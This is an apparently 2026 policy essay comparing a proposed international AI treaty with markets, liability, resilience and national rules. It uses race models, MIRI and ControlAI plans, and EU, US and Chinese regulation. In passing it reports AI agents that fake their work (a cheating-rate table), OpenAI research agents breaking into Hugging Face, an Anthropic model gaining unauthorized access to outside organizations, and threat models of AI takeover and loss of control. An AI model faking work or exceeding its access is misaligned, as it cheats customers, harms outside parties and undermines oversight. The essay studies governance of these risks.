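| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A skeptic can point to the top of the table, where OpenAI achieved a very low rate without any treaty. The bottom is harder to explain, because an agent that fakes its work cheats the paying customer, and competition ought to correct that harm. Yet the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Judging by the two Google models, a company's general attitude to safety cannot fully explain these differences.

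Customers may not have known, since faked work can be hard to spot and the tracker is new. If so, Zhang's view implies that the worst rates should fall now that buyers can compare them. Gray Swan's figures over the next year or two will test the claim better than this snapshot, which shows no trend. They will be weaker evidence on whether competition also protects people who are not customers.

### Who bears the harm

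OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so customers had no immediate reason to leave. The victim was not a subscriber, so it could not respond by cancelling. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Josh Marshall agrees with Sacks that liability is a key issue, but thinks the big technology companies have imposed costs on outsiders for a quarter of a century without properly accounting for them.

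Reputation offers outsiders some protection, because customers may avoid a company whose models attack other people's computers, if only for fear of being attacked themselves. But this protection depends on the public learning who was responsible. For five days in July, the public knew about the break-in but not about OpenAI's part in it. An attack by a less forthcoming company might never be traced.

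Liability could do more, because it can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. European law is moving in the direction Sacks favors. Constantin notes that from December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But these rules compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. They also apply to products on the market, whereas OpenAI was testing the research model internally. Hugging Face might be able to sue on other grounds, and it would have a better chance than most victims because OpenAI has admitted its involvement and published a detailed account.

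Liability fails for very large accidents because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $200 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Governments could require companies to carry insurance for the rest, but that would be regulation, and insurers can't cover unlimited losses either.

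Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in July but was more capable could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal. He runs a company that competes with OpenAI and might benefit from some forms of regulation, and his forecast may be wrong. But whoever makes the forecast, lawsuits deter a company less and less as the possible damage grows beyond what it could pay.

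The case for relying on the market is strongest for faults that customers experience, such as wrong answers, outages and faked work. It is weaker when the victim is not a customer, even if the victim can identify the culprit and sue. It is weakest for disasters too large for any company to pay for, which are the main reason people propose a treaty.

### Skeptical arguments that need no ideal market

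A skeptic can accept all this and still oppose a treaty, for instance out of worry about regulatory capture, which requires no faith in markets. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they proposed a structure for safety talks rather than concluding that companies should be left alone. Advocates can reply that without a treaty, companies have even more freedom to set those terms. That reply holds only if companies would find a treaty body harder to influence, which depends on who would staff and fund it.

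The skeptics' argument that regulation is slow is also realistic. In August, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. An article in Fortune (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But a treaty has an additional problem, because amending it may require every member's consent. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, a treaty that capped computing power would become less useful each year until the members agreed to lower the cap. Negotiators could let a technical committee adjust the cap, which would be faster but would give more power to unelected officials, the kind of danger that concerns Thierer.

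Delay also harms people, and Amodei does not deny it. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He believes this has changed and that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk. A skeptic can ask what researchers would do with the time and how anyone would know they had used it well, and both sides can argue about these questions without idealizing a treaty or the market.

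The most developed of these alternatives is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and describe resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

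A treaty skeptic can build on their position, though it doesn't defend an unregulated market. Better-secured software gives some protection against any AI system, whoever built it and whether or not the developer's government has signed a treaty. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July models soon. A treaty that restricted new training runs would do little about models already in circulation. Governments can also improve their own defenses without waiting for a rival to agree.

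Resilience would probably reduce what a treaty could add, because the two would prevent some of the same harm. On the invented risk index, the treaty lowered risk from 20 to 14. If better defenses alone lowered it to 16, and adding the treaty then lowered it to 12, the treaty would contribute 4 points instead of 6. It might still be worth having, but lower costs and shorter delays would be enough to make it not worth having.

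Advocates can reasonably reply that skeptics can idealize resilience too. Hospitals, water utilities and small businesses would have to do much of the work, many with old software and tight budgets. Anyone who expects an international inspectorate to be slow and underfunded should expect the same of many of these organizations. The agents got into Hugging Face even though it is a technology company, partly through previously unknown flaws. Advocates can add that some disasters may leave no chance to recover, and that slowing frontier AI development would give defenders more time to prepare.

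Much then depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities cause harm. If organizations take years to adopt AI, society has years to adjust to many of its effects, including lost jobs and bad automated decisions. The delay helps less against agents that break into other people's systems, since OpenAI's model could attack Hugging Face whether or not Hugging Face had adopted it. However, that attack began in tests with reduced safeguards and did little economic damage. One incident cannot show whether better defenses would arrive in time.

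## The advocates' comparison of an ideal treaty with a worst-case race

Advocates of a treaty doubt that anything short of a binding agreement would give defenders that time. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its developers intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Careful testing takes time, so a developer that tests more than its rivals falls behind, and each has a reason to test a little less. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide halt, argues that companies and countries will not stop for long, and risk their competitive advantage, unless the others stop too. Advocates therefore expect safety effort to keep falling until somebody builds a superintelligence that no one can control, which would threaten people in every country.

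By this argument, almost any treaty is better than none, even an imperfect one. Suppose the race carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, roughly the figure many experts give. With about eight billion people alive, an agreement that cut the chance to 9 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation, and hardly any burden of inspection or delay would outweigh that.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a treaty that increases the risk. A badly designed agreement that raised the chance from 10 percent to 11 would cause 80 million deaths in expectation. Advocates therefore have to show whether a real treaty would raise or lower the risk.

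### Two detailed plans

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti and three co-authors set out a three-phase plan from the campaign group ControlAI. Countries would first ban AI that improves other AI or can escape from the computers it runs on, and require licenses for models above a certain size. They would then set up international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. Once these were in place, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

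The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went further and drafted the articles of an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring by coalition authorities. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

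A cap on computing power would not limit AI capabilities for long by itself. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, five years from now 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 240 times as many today. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which should be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members could impose sanctions and, if other methods failed, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

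| Assumption about | The 2024 plan | The 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Countries adopt similar controls at home, and their joint institutions survive the rivalry between them | The United States and China lead, and nearly all other states join or give in to pressure |
| Compliance | Independent national regulators shut down illegal projects, and companies run honest internal checks | Inspectors and intelligence agencies find hidden chips and research, and sanctions or force stop open violations |
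| Timing | Countries act immediately, and the controls hold for 20 years | States begin with small steps, stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, and hold out for decades if necessary |

*A Narrow Path* promises that "with correct execution" its measures should prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and it sets the same condition for its international institutions. Like Zhang's "sufficient market forces," the phrase can make a promise true by definition, because execution may count as correct only when the measures work.

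Scher and colleagues are more candid about the flaws in their plan. They write that the political will for it does not exist, and that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also worry about secret projects inside member states and find it hard to predict how well the safeguards would work.

The advocates mostly compare their treaty with an unrestrained race. They mention gentler options, including licensing and better defenses, but reject them as insufficient. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but object that it might not be enough. By that standard, an arrangement that removed half the danger would fail. A government that could get a five-year pause but not a thirty-year one would need to know how much the shorter pause would reduce the risk.

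The advocates also expect leaders to join a treaty once they understand the danger. But leaders who understood it well enough to sign would presumably regulate their own companies more strictly even if negotiations failed, which would improve the outcome without a treaty. A treaty would still help, because a frightened government may hesitate to restrain its companies alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

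### Enforcement in China

Any plan of this kind depends heavily on China, but one critic found that *A Narrow Path* relies on institutions China's political system lacks. The plan needs regulators independent enough to shut down a powerful company's project. Chinese regulators face pressure from the central government, local governments and well-connected companies. They might overlook one underreported training run at first and eventually shield a leading lab.

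Local officials cause a separate problem, because their careers depend on growth and investment. Between 2013 and 2017, during Beijing's campaign to clean up the air, governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They changed their behavior only after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials might protect a local AI company in the same way. The company might also train several models below the licensing limit and merge them. Beijing's own interests could also change. While China needs foreign chips, breaking an agreement could do it great harm, but that harm will shrink as Chinese factories catch up.

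The critic still considered an agreement with China possible. China's nuclear power industry also lacks a truly independent regulator, yet international inspectors work there alongside competent state agencies, and by most accounts the arrangement is a success. A treaty could rely on outside verification and central inspection teams instead of independent regulators. The MIRI draft already tends toward this approach, since it supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check on each other.

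The critic also thought the United States and its leading labs may currently be the greater obstacle. American regulators also face pressure from presidents and companies, so a plan that assumes regulators are independent needs as much scrutiny for the United States as for China.

### Whether the details can wait

Some skeptics object that nobody can say what an AI treaty would contain. David Manheim, who has worked on ways to verify AI agreements, replies that countries with a clear shared goal settle the rules as they negotiate and can update them later. He notes that governments proposed a pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what it should achieve, and he thinks they ended up with almost no real commitments. Nuclear powers, by contrast, agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they negotiated a long series of treaties that each dealt with part of the problem. When a reader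 pointed out that MIRI had already drafted a treaty, Manheim answered that complete proposals of that kind go nowhere and would not determine what a real agreement contains.

His reply rebuts the claim that talks cannot begin. It does much less to show that a treaty would be better than the baseline, because analysts cannot estimate the effect of rules that nobody has written. One treaty might ban research and permit military strikes, while another might require only safety tests. Both could help prevent unsafe superintelligence, but their drawbacks and chances of success would be very different.

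A shared goal may not be enough either. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how, and more than two decades passed before they agreed on a treaty to stop their spread. Manheim admits the world was lucky that nuclear weapons developed slowly. He also says experts agree that AI poses a common danger, but governments would have to agree too, and the American government has so far rejected calls for much milder oversight.

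### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the worst-case race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They showed how competition could lead teams to cut safety effort even though each fears a disaster.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

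A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1 case out of *n* in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

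s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with µ, because a high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster for a few values, including cases where teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
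|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. This matters for treaties because inspections reveal capabilities. If a treaty made every team's capability public but left the teams free to cut safety, the risk would fall from 56 to 42 percent in the third row and rise from 33 to 42 percent in the last.

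The model also includes the advocates' worst case. When µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the teams take no precautions. But other values produce much less danger, and nobody has measured µ or enmity for real AI developers. The model also omits customers, courts and regulators, which make up most of a realistic baseline. Besides a treaty, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

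### When states have selfish reasons to hold back

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than a hated rival's victory. Newer work drops that assumption and finds that holding back may be in a state's purely selfish interest.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and revise them step by step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at all mental tasks.

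| Outcome for a state | Payoff that supporters of racing assume | Payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because it raises the risk of several catastrophes, including a takeover by AI, misuse and a preventive war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, which could steal its models or sabotage its data centers. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence. The result is a stag hunt, in which each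 state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

The numbers show only a ranking, and that ranking depends on the last revision. Without it, mutual restraint would still be worth 3, the same as racing alone, so racing would never be the worse choice and would be the better one whenever the rival raced. The case for restraint therefore depends on what cooperation would achieve, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assess how likely states are to cooperate to the extent required. They point to cooperation between rivals during the Cold War and argue that verification and penalties could make cheating less attractive. This makes cooperation possible, but a government could not judge from it how much cooperation to expect.

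*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. The result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, relative to how good a safe victory would be.

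Their formulas give two thresholds. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The figures below are for evenly matched states.

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
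| Smaller advantage for the winner, little technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first situation, both states race if they think a loss of control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause even without a treaty. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

These thresholds are surprisingly low for a danger that might include human extinction. If states are racing anyway, their leaders may not believe the 15 percent figure, or the model may leave out something important. The paper mentions elections, which push politicians toward short-term decisions.

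The model also idealizes the pause. It assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that a safe victory is worth as much after a long wait as after a short one. The first assumption makes little difference. If a pause left a 5 percent risk, the lower threshold in the first situation would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0. The second could matter more, especially to a leader who hopes to claim the benefits before the next election.

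Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that competition still dominates, but they think a moratorium may be closer than people assume because concern about AI is rising. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when governments held safety summits and founded safety institutes. The Trump administration's later hostility to regulation shows that official concern can also fall.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a broader kind of failure, in which the United States loses the race, the race leads to war, or people lose control of the winning system. A war might start because each side misjudged the balance of power or left too little time for decisions in a crisis. In their view, a race would also increase secrecy and take time and resources away from safety research.

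They are less hopeful than many advocates about formal limits. States might not accept the monitoring that a moratorium would require, and better algorithms would probably eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An international agency would face some of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy. But they think joint safety research might succeed where those proposals fail, and that even one country's research could help everyone, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Governments could share alignment research in a similar way without a treaty, so an advocate should include some of this sharing in the no-treaty baseline.

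### How much of a race there is

The United States talks as if it were racing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In China, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He finds little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers.

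There is also evidence of restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They pointed out that the US government had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These would be strange decisions for a government that thought its survival depended on staying ahead, although pressure from chip companies may also explain them.

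Companies have not behaved as they would in a worst-case race either. OpenAI delayed major training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of two leading companies have endorsed pacing. The teams in Armstrong's model would do neither when µ is close to 0.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, has made the fullest case against the story of a race between two superpowers. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. He has found no support for the idea that China is racing to AGI in public statements or in public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources. Elsewhere he describes the story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated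 actors."

He also thinks the story has influenced policy. In The Wire China, he links it to the Biden administration's export controls on chips, and notes that American companies have used it to demand energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, traces the same message through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

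A story can be true even if companies profit from it. China could also have a program that public evidence would not reveal. Chinese labs are not far behind. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute describes them as "doggedly in pursuit" and predicts that they will follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence, though its author doubts that being first would bring a decisive advantage. Close competitors can still frighten a leading lab into cutting corners, whatever their governments intend.

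Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that American companies are racing, so his criticism leaves part of the advocates' case intact. But it does affect the choice of remedy. If most of the pressure comes from competition between companies in one country, that country's government could relieve much of it with national law. How long the relief would last depends on whether Chinese developers are mainly following American companies or would race past them if they slowed down. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up, but they admit that nobody knows how far beyond that point superintelligence is.

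Present conditions may also be a poor guide to the years a treaty would cover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that talk of a race could provoke a real one, because China may decide it has to compete, and Rendall and colleagues give the same warning. Advocates who call the race unstoppable to win support for a treaty could add to that danger. They also weaken their own case, since the fear they describe would tempt states to defect from a treaty too.

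A realistic baseline is probably much less dangerous than the worst-case race, though it could get worse. On the invented risk index, a weak agreement that resulted in a risk of 30 would look excellent against a worst-case baseline of 50, but it would raise the risk from a realistic baseline of 20. A real agreement might raise the risk by making governments complacent while secret projects continued, or by revealing how close the competitors were without limiting what they did next.

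Enforcement could do harm too. The MIRI draft permits military operations as a last resort, and the most likely targets of its strongest measures include states with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think it might take the risk if the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. A bluff would deter less than the treaty's drafters hope. But if the threat is serious, anyone who counts preventive war as a danger of a race must also count it as a danger of the treaty.

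## National rules and company commitments without a treaty

Without a treaty, frontier AI developers would still have laws to obey. The European Union, California and China already regulate them, New York will soon, and the largest American companies have made voluntary safety commitments. The no-treaty baseline should include these laws and commitments, but only at the strength they have in practice, which depends on who checks compliance and what happens to companies that fall short.

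| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
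| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and serious incidents | The state attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | The state attorney general and a new oversight office |
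| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Content controls and lawful training data; a security assessment and registration if the service could sway public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration, which can order a service to suspend |

### Europe's new powers

A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks. If training one took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk," and the heavier duties in the table apply. A developer can sign a code of practice to show that it is complying, or comply in another way.

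Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for the first year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

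The enforcement reported so far consists of questions to companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models for more information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to September 1. The Office has questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. It questioned them because it found their voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

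The AI Office's power to demand answers is an advantage over a voluntary investigation. METR and Redwood Research could study only the parts of the July incident that OpenAI agreed to let them examine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that a company can be fined just for refusing a request from the AI Office.

It is less clear that the Act covers what happened, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That could exclude the internal research model behind most of the July activity. The Commission could reply that the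 agents attacked an outside company, but the courts may have to settle the question.

The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office did not yet have its new powers in July, but they might not have helped, because officials have to know about an incident before they can ask about it.

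### American states and the federal government

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which few other laws cover.

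The attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about following it. This gives some voluntary promises legal force. A company can still change a promise by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The law doesn't define these as frontier models, although a company that has trained even one larger model still counts as a frontier developer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

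New York's law has no enforcement record because it has not taken effect, and California's has had less than a year to build one.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a newer Trump order should go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

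The administration has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the White House has also wanted Congress to override (preempt) them. The Senate rejected one attempt in 2025, 99 to 1. AGORA, a policy database, still listed a later White House plan as a proposal in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

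Federal officials can still use older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Nobody has established a violation, but Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC's power also matters for voluntary pledges, because a company that advertises independent audits but never has them may be deceiving its customers.

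### China's rules

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but mostly to address different dangers. Measures issued in 2023 require companies to keep forbidden content out of their products, and hundreds of services have registered with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Officials enforce these rules. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign. But the measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company running tests like OpenAI's in July would probably not have been covered.

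This may change. China's economic planning agency has said that the country will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Standards that covered training would address much more of the risk that concerns treaty advocates. They are still only a plan, so a fair baseline should treat them as uncertain.

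### What the companies have promised and done

In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories. Employees cannot bind their employers, but they are hard to replace, so executives have some reason to listen.

Amodei proposed three steps in September, but only the first was in his power. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access much like that of employees, which he compared to the access of supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The other two steps need the cooperation of rival companies, governments or both. He noted that some coordination among companies is legally difficult without government support.

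By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported. It had also gone beyond the first step. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several changes:

- Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
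- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones.

These steps require some sacrifice from Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. A company that trained four such models a year would go a total of eight weeks without research help from its newest model, but it could keep using the previous one. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and says it may become longer.

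He hopes that rivals will copy such practices, a process he calls a "race to the top." His evidence is mostly about recruitment. When candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he writes, those companies soon become more interested in it. Safety practices could plausibly spread this way without customers demanding them, although he is not a neutral witness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company can lead this race only by also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to join both races. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

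The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the other three layers.

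This is a sensible design, and the second and fourth layers address a real weakness. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach independent directors. But the accord creates no legal requirements and no public body to check compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves.

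OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, was more ambitious and less complete. In it, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

Companies would need a shared way to measure capability. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a text, and OpenAI treats low perplexity as a rough sign of general intelligence.

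Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model a much better hacker or researcher without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan therefore expects a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which they could use to build more dangerous models while obeying the limit.

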